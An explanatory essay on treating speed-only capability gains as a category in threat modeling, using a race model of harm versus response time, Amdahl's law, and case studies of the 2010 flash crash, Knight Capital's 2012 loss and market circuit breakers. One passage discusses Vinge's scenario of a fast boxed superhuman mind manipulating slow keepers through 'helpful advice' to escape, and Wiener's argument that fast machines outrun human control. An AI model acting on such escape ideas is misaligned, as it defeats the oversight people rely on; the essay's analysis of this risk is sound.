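# Speed-only capability gains as a distinct category in threat modeling

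## What a speed-only gain is, and why its separate status is disputed

Threat modeling means working out who or what might cause harm, by which steps, and what stands in the way. Threat models for AI systems usually cover what a system makes possible and for whom. Neither question covers a speed-only gain, in which someone does the same task, by the same method and to the same standard, in less elapsed time. For example, an archivist who needed a month to search ten thousand files for one name now needs an hour and finds the same files. The size of such a gain is measured by the acceleration factor, which is the old elapsed time divided by the new, so a factor of 2 means twice as fast.

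AI systems rarely increase speed without changing something else. A system may also bring a new capability, meaning an outcome that the actor could not have reached before, however long it took. It may let people without the usual training achieve a familiar outcome. Or it may run as many copies at once, so that more jobs finish each day although no single job finishes sooner. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates most of these differences with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. The example leaves out wider access, which a recipe simple enough for a beginner would illustrate.

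Extra copies are easy to confuse with extra speed, because copies also finish a job sooner when the work can be divided. A hundred clerks with a hundred files each would finish the archivist's search in a hundredth of the time. Many jobs cannot be divided this way. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

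Published threat models often group running more copies of an AI with running it faster. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) distinguishes "capability uplift", better skills that let more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. Throughput uplift therefore covers both copies and speed, which call for different defenses. Ten times as many attacks at the old pace require more defenders, but a single attack at ten times the pace requires a faster response, which hiring more defenders may not provide.

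To distinguish the changes, the same Google DeepMind team proposed measuring time to completion against a human or non-AI baseline, success rate, the expertise a user still needs, and how easily the AI repeats a task across targets. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges in their tests, and they concluded that frontier AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale. That conclusion is based on a model from early 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. The number of challenges solved also doesn't, by itself, show that anyone worked faster.

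These distinctions matter because of how AI developers decide on precautions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI abilities require which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or review the system further. Most thresholds describe something a model can do or help someone do, though some concern pace. To judge how close a model is to a threshold, evaluators test it directly or measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs with AI than with other tools.

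How a speed-only gain affects measured performance depends on the study's time limit. If a study gives participants unlimited time and grades the final result, the gain doesn't affect their grades. If it stops everyone after five hours, faster participants get further and score higher, so their speed looks like ability. An uplift figure is therefore of little use for identifying speed-only gains unless the time limit is reported with it.

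### The race between harm and response

Whether a speed-only gain adds any risk depends on what the faster process is racing against. Let A be the time a harmful process takes from its start to the harm. Let D be the response time: the time defenders, supervisors or institutions need to notice the process and stop it. If both clocks start together, harm gets through when A is shorter than D, and the exposure is

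max(0, D − A),

that is, D minus A, or zero where the subtraction gives a negative number. A few cases, all in days, show how unevenly this behaves.

| Change | A before | A after | D before | D after | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow process, twice as fast | 100 | 50 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Process near the response time, ten times as fast | 20 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
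| Process already ahead, twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Process and response both ten times as fast | 20 | 2 | 14 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

When responders need 14 days (D) to respond to a harmful process, cutting the time that process takes (A) from 100 days to 50 changes nothing, because the responders still finish first. Cutting A from 20 days to 2 saves far less time but opens a 12-day gap, because the process now finishes before the responders do. Further cuts add little, since exposure can never exceed D. If both sides speed up by the same factor, the slower side remains slower. The acceleration factor of a harmful process alone therefore doesn't determine how dangerous the acceleration is, which also depends on the starting value of A and whether D changed.

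Security engineers have reasoned like this for decades. In Times Higher Education, the consultant Winn Schwartau recalled devising a rule that a network counts as secure if its protection lasts longer than detection and reaction combined. Schwartau proposed exposure time as the measure of maximum risk.

Guards at nuclear sites work to a similar rule. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a training presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, compares an intruder's timeline with the guards' timeline to see which ends first. It improves on the simple model by starting the clock at the first alarm, so the guards must arrive within the task time the intruder has left. Working faster therefore helps the intruder only after the first point at which someone could notice. An intruder who prepares twice as fast at home gains no advantage over the guards.

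Actual timings are scarce. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) searched a public database of 5,856 data breaches for them. Among the incidents that involved hacking or malware, 150 gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Only five gave an exact time for getting the data out, ranging from two days to two months. In the four cases where the two times could be compared, the data was taken before anyone noticed.

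In one incident, from July 2013, the theft took two days and defenders took fifteen to discover the intrusion. An instantaneous theft would have added only two days to the thirteen days of exposure, so slow discovery accounted for nearly all the exposure. Five cases are very few, and the sample is biased because it leaves out intrusions that defenders stopped before any theft. Farhang and Grossklags call the available data insufficient. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat every speed-up by attackers as a large new danger, because in some fields attackers were already finishing before defenders discovered them.

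The model also treats D as one number, but D is rarely constant, and average response times understate what a faster process can exploit. Farhang and Grossklags open with a hijacking in February 2014, when an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot diverted a flight to Geneva and told ground control about it. Detection was immediate, but the plane landed at 6:02 in the morning, and the Swiss Air Force, which did not operate before eight on weekdays, sent no escort. If a response usually takes 14 days but occasionally takes 60, then the cut from 100 days to 50 does open a gap when the response is slow.

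### Why a fast step may not make a fast process

A harmful process, like any other, has steps that AI speeds up and steps that it does not. A bottleneck is a step that does not get faster and so limits the acceleration of the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument about processors in 1967, and it carries over to any sequence of work. If the accelerated part took a share p of the original time and now runs k times as fast, the whole runs faster by a factor of

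1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Suppose a 100-day project consists of 60 days of desk work and 40 days of deliveries, physical tests and waiting. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, those 60 days shrink to 6 and the project takes 46 days, making it about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still need 40 days, so speeding up desk work alone can't make the project more than 2.5 times faster.

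The overall gain is smaller when AI speeds up a smaller share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time and becomes twenty times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of only 1.235, and the ceiling is 1.25 however fast that stage becomes. The 20% is an assumption, not a measurement of real chip projects. The paper also cautions that real workflows are not serial. Where steps overlap, shortening one that nobody was waiting for saves no time. But the accelerated share can also grow, because AI that starts out writing designs may later help to specify and check them.

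The steps that resist speeding up differ by field. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to teams of AI agents and treats human thought about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the serial computation, so adding agents shortens only the routine part. The paper's simulations show what follows from that assumption but don't test it, and the assumption gets weaker as AI systems take on more of the unfamiliar parts themselves. The paper also cites computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. For threat modeling, that means more attacks at the same pace, which is a gain from having more copies.

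In biomedicine, the limits are more physical. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), a review of the evidence, reports some speed-ups of ten times or more, but often for single sub-tasks or under favorable conditions. It ranks biological and physical limits as perhaps the most fundamental constraint. Automated laboratories can schedule experiments around living material, but they do not change its intrinsic limits.

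Amdahl's law and the race model are best used together. If the response takes 14 days, faster desk work alone can never let the 100-day project above outrun the responders, because 40 days of other work remain at any speed. Suppose instead that the project has 90 days of desk work and 10 of everything else. A tenfold speed-up in desk work cuts the total to 19 days, which is still too slow. At a factor of 22.5 the project takes exactly 14 days, and with any greater speed-up it finishes before the response. An evaluator who reported only "ten times faster at desk work" would have told a defender almost nothing. Adding the 10 fixed days would have let the defender work out how close the project was to outrunning the response.

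Responders have bottlenecks as well. If approvals and the wait for a weekly maintenance window take up seven of their fourteen days, no analysis tool can get them below seven. This is the main reason to doubt that both sides will speed up equally. When an attack consists of software steps and the defense depends on committee approval, the same AI model speeds up the attack much more than the defense.

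### Whether speed deserves a category of its own

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), made an early case for treating speed separately in *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, granted that machines might never exceed human intelligence but argued that they could still escape human control, because people would understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. Criticism of the machine might then be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

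Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no information about where his limbs are. The owner may likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. In the terms of the race model, Wiener worried about detection more than reaction. In one of the article's illustrations, a factory set to maximum output bankrupts its owner, who finds out too late that it should have stopped making bottles six months earlier. Nothing in that example happens at inhuman speed, but the owner is still slower than the factory. People were also slower than the market, on a scale of minutes, in May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered before most people could react.

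In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge takes the idea to an extreme in response to a proposal to confine superhuman machines and use only their advice. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner last about five minutes for the keepers. Vinge calls such a mind "weak superhumanity" because its only advantage is speed.

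This argument that speed alone can defeat a safeguard is hard to fault, but it shows less about how quickly the safeguard fails. The prisoner's advice has to pass through the keepers, who read and act at their own rate, so they are a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl described. A mind running a million times faster has far more time to prepare each message, but the keepers' pace still limits how many messages it can get through, and keepers who know this can ration them.

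The view opposed to Wiener's is that speed needs no category because any competent threat model already includes it. Schwartau's rule and Aragon's two timelines are good evidence for this, as is Farhang and Grossklags's game, in which a defender chooses when to reset a system given its protection, detection and reaction times. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) provides a more general example. It uses a formula common in national security work, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. AI affects all three terms, and the report places speed chiefly under consequence because shorter response times make failures harder to address.

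That placement shows how a model can include speed and still handle it badly. When factors are multiplied, a small increase in one raises the total proportionately. In the race model, the same increase may have no effect or may make a safe system insecure. It is also unclear why speed belongs under consequence, since a guard force that arrives too late looks like a vulnerability. The Federation's analysts concede much of this, calling the formula a heuristic and warning that its three terms do not vary independently.

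A bigger difficulty for this view is that the tests used to inform threat models often don't measure speed. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, evaluators of AI cyber skills often report scores or success rates, and a success rate cannot provide a value for A. So the people who say that speed is merely a parameter are right about nuclear sites, where someone measures it, but too generous about AI evaluation. Evaluators could fix this without treating speed as a separate category if they recorded how long whole processes take, alongside the response times of the people who would have to intervene.

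Some go further and would turn regulators' attention away from faster versions of old harms. In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier argues that regulators should concentrate on abilities that let malicious actors do what was "previously impossible or impractical", and leave "mere intensifications of familiar problems" to existing law with modest changes. Frazier counts deepfakes among the familiar problems, though they are easier to make and more convincing than older fakes. One reason Frazier gives is that broad rules weigh most on small firms that cannot afford compliance departments, and many of those firms' products pose no new threat.

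The race model partly supports Frazier. Most accelerations resemble the cut from 100 days to 50, and a rule that reacted to every one of them would waste a lot of effort. But a cut from 20 days to 2 clearly intensifies a familiar problem, and it still defeats the existing arrangements Frazier would rely on.

Frazier's own examples blur the line between speed-only gains and true leaps. The essay's list of true leaps includes cyberattacks by systems that "operate continuously at machine speed", and its test admits anything formerly impractical, which includes much work that was only too slow. Frazier acknowledges that privacy is a borderline case and offers the framework as a guide rather than a rigid classification. It probably can't be more than a guide.

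The third view in the dispute is that enough speed is itself a new capability. The best-known picture of this is Bostrom's speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo), drawing on Bostrom's book, defines it as a system with the same abilities as an ordinary human mind that works at a much higher speed. It is defined separately from a quality superintelligence, which *Quality superintelligence* (Pablo and Leo), drawing on the same book, describes as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

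Bostrom imagines a brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage, in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. No single human could do all the work of that day, because no one lives for a millennium.

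How much this proves depends on who counts as the actor. Suppose a problem needs 300 years of one expert's thought. At ten times the speed it takes 30 years, which is a long career, and at ten thousand times it takes eleven days. For a lone researcher, that is a new capability. A university or a state outlives its staff, so it could always have done the work in principle, and if the work can be divided, thirty people could finish it in ten years. The clause "however long it took" in the definition of a new capability therefore needs a limit, which should be the longest time the actor could really have given to the task. A gain is speed-only if the actor could already have finished the task within that limit. A gain that brings the task within the limit is a new capability for that actor, even though the method has not changed.

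Vinge's prisoner example shows the value of speed, but the same essay argues against the stronger claim that speed can replace ability altogether. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed", it proposes, and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. The implied answer is no. Extra time lets a mind do more of the thinking it is already capable of, but some outcomes require thinking it cannot do. Wilks (2019), replying to Bostrom, is more dismissive and finds it hard to connect speed as such with any advance in a program's intelligence, since enough parallel machines can always supply more speed. That is true of searching a memory, the task under discussion, but not of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last. In such reasoning, a faster mind has an advantage that many slower minds working in parallel cannot match.

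*Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that fast minds and better minds have different "direct reach", since each is good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because either could eventually build the other. If he is right, speed leads to new capability through research. But the fast mind must still do that research, and an evaluator could watch for the resulting capability and test it separately.

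Nobody has built a brain emulation, and the very large speedup figures come from arithmetic about hardware. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figure of components ten million times faster than neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, supposes that a computer needs a thousand sequential operations to imitate one neural spike, and still arrives at thought ten thousand times faster than a human's. Both figures describe how fast a digital brain could think, but physical events would take as long as before. In Bostrom's example, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed sees a dropped teacup fall for what seems like hours. Faster thinking would therefore bring a task of centuries within reach only if those centuries would have been spent thinking.

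## The flash crash of May 2010 and the Knight Capital loss of 2012

Financial markets have already seen old work become much faster. Long before computers, dealers worked as market makers, standing ready to buy from anyone who wanted to sell and to sell at a slightly higher price to anyone who wanted to buy. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers hold the goods until a buyer appears. The gap between the two prices compensates them for the risk that the goods lose value while they wait. To stay in business, market makers keep their stock small and sell it soon.

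High-frequency trading is automated trading that places and cancels orders within fractions of a second. Much of it is market making. Another strategy is to trade against stale quotes. When news raises the price, the fast trader buys from a dealer who hasn't yet updated their quote, then sells at the new price. People did this by hand on Nasdaq in the 1990s, and dealers called them bandits. Computers cut the delay from seconds to thousandths of a second. That makes high-frequency trading close to a speed-only gain, although one program can also watch more prices at once than any person could.

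### The crash of May 6, 2010

In October 2010, staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Funds sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in the price of the shares they own.

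The market was already nervous. In *Crash Cart* (2010), the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton blamed much of the nervousness on worsening economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Reuters' *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge* named the seller as Waddell & Reed. It used a program designed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

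High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. But they don't keep what they buy, and within minutes they were selling too, largely to one another, which the regulators called hot-potato trading. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Meanwhile arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

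By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic exchange rule then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but no contracts could change hands until an auction set a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to rise.

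Many individual shares kept falling. Firms had set their trading systems to shut off after a sharp price move so that a person could look at the market before restarting them. Some firms stayed out, while orders to sell kept arriving. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and by 2:50 they were back at $39.51. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, many of them on behalf of small investors. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

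The selling program turned trading volume into more selling. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day the joint report came out, describes the loop: the first sales raised the volume, and the program then sold faster. The strength of such a loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. Suppose that the rest of the market trades B contracts a minute, and that every contract the program sells adds m contracts to the volume, counting the sale itself and any resales. The program's sales then settle at

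0.09B / (1 − 0.09m)

contracts a minute. If nobody resells anything, m is 1 and sales come to just under 10% of B. If resales bring m to 6, the pace doubles. Once m passes about 11, sales never settle and grow from one minute to the next. The true value of m that afternoon is hard to pin down, but hot-potato trading raises it, and computers can pass a contract around far more often in a minute than people can. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of lecture slides, makes the same connection between hot-potato volume and the pace of the sale.

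### Whether fast traders caused the fall

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data for this question. They used confidential records of every regular daytime trade in the June 2010 E-mini from May 3 to May 6. The records identified the account on each side and which side initiated the trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days.

The E-mini has no official market makers, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted accounts by behavior. They counted an account as an intermediary if, over the three days before the crash, it traded at least ten contracts on some day, usually ended the day with a net position of no more than 5% of its trading, and stayed close to that position from minute to minute. They labeled the 16 intermediaries with the most trades High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. One of the 16 traded roughly 30 times as often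 as a typical Market Maker. They did not sort accounts by reaction time, but a later study of order messages confirmed that the 16 operated in milliseconds.

The 16 fast-trading accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Both bought as prices fell, but shortly before the pause the fast traders aggressively sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, while prices dropped significantly further. The Market Makers kept theirs until after the pause.

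Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast traders and the Market Makers changed their behavior during the fall. For each second, they related the change in each group's holdings to price changes in that second and the 20 before it, first on the three ordinary days and then during the fall. The relationship stayed statistically about the same for the fast traders but changed for the Market Makers.

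This finding shows that the fast traders didn't panic, but not that they were harmless. On ordinary days they already traded just ahead of price moves. They made 34% of aggressive purchases overall, but almost 58% of those in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Selling just before prices fall may cost other traders little on a calm day and still push a falling market lower. Kirilenko and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from their regressions, since prices and holdings affect each other. Kyle says more bluntly in his slides that fast traders were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. That is convincing on how the fall started, but the sale of 2,000 contracts into a market with hardly any buyers suggests that fast traders made it worse, at least in the final seconds.

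### Rival accounts

The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected to the regulators' emphasis on one seller. It said in October 2010 that the sale was a legitimate hedge, entered in small orders, and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It added that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support this point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

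Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that, during the fall, investors who were building up or cutting long-term positions together sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. The program's sales of 35,000 contracts were about as large as that imbalance. Without them, and if nobody else had acted differently, long-term buying and selling would have roughly matched. The program looks small as a share of total volume because so much of that volume was the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

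Analysts also disagree over how the program sold. The market data firm Nanex argued that it only posted offers and waited for others to take them, which would have put less pressure on prices. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the splitting of US trading among many venues. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices on different venues close together by buying where the price is lower and selling where it is higher. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken between the E-mini and the main exchange-traded fund that follows the same index. If so, buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other. Ananth Madhavan's work on exchange-traded funds also points to fragmentation, because the funds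 that traded at absurd prices tended to be those whose trading was more fragmented. Fragmentation explains the chaos in individual securities better than it explains the fall in the E-mini, which trades on a single venue.

David Easley and two co-authors found abnormally one-sided trading in the hours before the crash, a sign that market makers were already at risk. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with adding to the imbalance by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Chilton said in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and none of these accounts rules out the others.

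### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC traced the mistake to a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

The function belonged to a router, a program that takes a customer's order, splits it into smaller ones and sends these to the exchanges. The function originally counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never retested the old function, which stayed on its servers. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on the old function for a different purpose. A technician failed to install the new code on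 one of the eight servers. Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch started the old function, which had no count to show when an order was complete. The router sent millions of smaller orders to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short $3.15 billion of others, which it didn't own.

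From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with an error message that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up, but the monitoring screen lagged under the heavy volume and wasn't connected to the router, so it couldn't stop the trading. Engineers searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there too.

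The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC judged that when controls are missing, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event."

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where they accumulated, but at that rate the account would have passed the limit in the first second, too quickly for any human supervisor to enforce it. A clerk who forgot to cross off completed orders would have made the same mistake, but a colleague would have noticed before it did nearly as much damage.

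But speed explains only what happened after the market opened at 9:30. The faulty function had sat unused for years, and Knight had 89 minutes of warning that morning before the open, so the first chance to detect the problem came long before the fast process started. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. It corrected that system without asking whether others could fail in similar ways.

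### How much of the damage came from speed

The crash of October 19, 1987, is a good test because people still carried out most trading then. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% that day. In the 2010 crash, it was down about 9% at its lowest point and closed about 3% down. Automated selling rules also played a part in 1987. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a formula for selling index futures as prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further. This feedback loop took hours, and its selling responded to price, whereas the 2010 program responded to trading volume.

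A feedback loop can cause a severe crash without machine speed. In 1987 the responders had a whole trading day and still didn't stop the fall. Under the race model, speeding up a process that was already too fast for its responders should add little harm. The two crashes fit that prediction, but two cases with different economic backgrounds can't prove it.

The market also recovered faster in 2010 than in 1987. The E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level within 23 minutes of the pause, whereas the Dow took about two years to regain its 1987 peak. In 2010 the buyers were as fast as the sellers once they were willing to trade. Some investors still lost money, because exchanges canceled only the trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An investor whose shares sold at 55% below that price had to bear the loss.

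The seller's own earlier sale is the strongest evidence that pace mattered. According to the joint report, the same fund company had previously made a sale of similar size, and its first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On May 6 the sale took about 20 minutes, an acceleration factor of at least 15. Before the pause, the program was selling roughly 2,600 contracts a minute. Fast traders and Market Makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, an amount the program could have sold them in a little over two minutes if those traders had found nobody to sell to. At the earlier pace, this would have taken at least 24 minutes, long enough for lower prices to draw in other buyers.

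However, the fund company had also changed its method. For the earlier sale it had combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. On May 6 it left out price and time, which made the sale faster. A price limit would have slowed or stopped the sale however fast the computers were. The 2010 crash is therefore weaker evidence about speed-only gains than its name suggests, and Knight's loss is better evidence. The rate of trading did not cause Knight's original mistake, but it turned what would have been a nuisance into a near-bankruptcy.

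### Price jumps too quick for people

Both events lasted long enough for people to watch them happen, but much shorter ones are common. Soon after the 2010 crash, Nanex noticed jumps in single stocks that were over before anyone could react, and called them mini flash crashes. Its definition requires a stock's price to move at least 0.8% in one direction in less than 1.5 seconds.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that once trading is too fast for people to intervene in real time, it enters "a new behavioural regime" and is no longer just a quicker version of what came before. In their account, crowds of competing algorithms cause sudden price jumps, which became more frequent around the financial collapse of 2008. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* reports that they counted 18,520 jumps between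 2006 and 2011, and that about a dozen a day were still occurring later. If they are right, a large enough gain in speed also changes what happens in a market, so it is no longer a speed-only gain.

Other researchers found simpler causes. Golub, Keane and Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), blamed market rules and fragmentation. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, and traders aggressively used a type of order that sweeps across several exchanges at once. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018), found that in at least 60% of events a single market order produced the largest part of the price change. A person could have sent an oversized order like that, so a mini flash crash doesn't require many algorithms acting together.

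In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) extended that work to 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 jumps were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when heavy buying forced short sellers to buy as well. Before a typical jump, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened, a sign that few orders were left. The jumps clustered just after the market opened at 9:30 and just after it closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many orders. Larger moves also tended to come with less trading. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that a shortage of orders causes most jumps, whoever is trading, and that fast reactions between algorithms do not seem to be responsible.

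Henrichs and colleagues' data fit this explanation well but can't show who thinned the market. The records include prices and trades, without identifying the traders or listing all waiting orders. If fast traders withdrew their orders moments before a jump, the data would show the same wide gap. The researchers acknowledge that full order records would help, and they don't rule out other mechanisms.

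The claim that people can't intervene holds either way, since nobody can stop a jump that is over in a second and a half. But it is partly true by definition, because Nanex's rule excludes anything slower. People also don't necessarily need to intervene. Mini flash crashes affect one stock at a time, and Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of them had almost reversed after a single trade. However, fewer than 40% recovered completely within the next 100 trades, so a fast market doesn't necessarily correct its own jumps.

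## Market rules that act on speed

After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges began to write rules about speed, starting with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. According to an SEC history, the first version, from 1988, stopped all share trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. But a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage of an index as the index rises. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. By October 1997 the first trigger had been raised to 350 points, but that was less than 5% of the Dow, and a one-day fall of about 7% that month set off both halts.

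*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an investor guide on the SEC's website, lists the current triggers, which are percentage falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall stops it for the rest of the day. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20% trigger applies.

A trading halt pauses the harmful process while people keep working on a response. Suppose a wave of selling needs 10 minutes to do its damage and the responders need 20. With a 15-minute halt, the damage takes 25 minutes, so the responders finish first. This works because the damage comes from trading, so nobody can sell at an absurd price while the market is shut.

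In March 2020, fear of COVID-19 set off the 7% halt on four days. According to the New York Stock Exchange's account in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, but the futures exchange in Chicago didn't receive the automatic signal. Its staff were already on a conference call before each trigger, but they still needed about a minute to halt trading by hand. Only about 4,400 contracts traded in that time. In May 2010, however, fast traders exchanged several times as many within seconds, so a minute's delay could matter much more on another day.

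An industry working group concluded that the four halts had calmed the market. After trading resumed, prices soon became about as steady as on other turbulent days that spring. However, the group had no similar falls without a halt for comparison, and turbulence often fades by itself. The market closed 9.5% down on March 12 and 12% down on March 16, well below the level that had triggered the halts. These further falls don't show that the halts failed, because halts are meant to interrupt panic, and investors in March 2020 had good reasons to think that companies were worth less.

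### Price bands on single stocks

A market-wide halt can't help when a few stocks collapse but the index doesn't. After May 2010, exchanges tried simple pauses for single stocks, and in April 2013 they began to replace them with price bands. The band for a large company usually runs from 5% below to 5% above its average price over the past five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. With a 5% band, Accenture's shares couldn't have gone straight from $40 to one cent, because exchanges would have refused any trade below about $38.

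The rule gives trading programs and people different amounts of time. The band acts at once, trading programs then have 15 seconds to bring in new orders, and if that isn't enough, people get five minutes to look at the stock. Trading programs usually resolve the episode without people. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), which made the bands permanent, cites two analyses in which over 90% of these episodes ended in less than five seconds.

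The width of a price band is a compromise between blocking absurd prices and letting trading adjust to news without interruption. Exchanges used to double the width for the first 15 minutes of the day, when prices move most, and a disproportionate share of clearly mistaken trades happened then. The return to normal width at 9:45 was also enough by itself to pause trading in stocks that weren't unusually volatile.

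In 2019 the SEC let the exchanges stop doubling the width of price bands in the first 15 minutes of trading. Based on past data, the change could have quadrupled the number of times stocks hit the band or paused in that period. The exchanges replied that traders would adjust their orders to the narrower band, and the SEC asked to see whether they did.

### How halts fail

On the morning of August 24, 2015, the market-wide breaker failed to trigger and the price bands triggered far too often. By 9:35 the largest fund that follows the S&P 500 had fallen 7.8%, which should have been enough for a halt. But the index never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, according to SEC staff research reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index generally takes each stock's price from its home exchange, and at 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its stocks in the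 index. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest, so the breaker's response, though automatic and fast, depended on data that was partly three days old.

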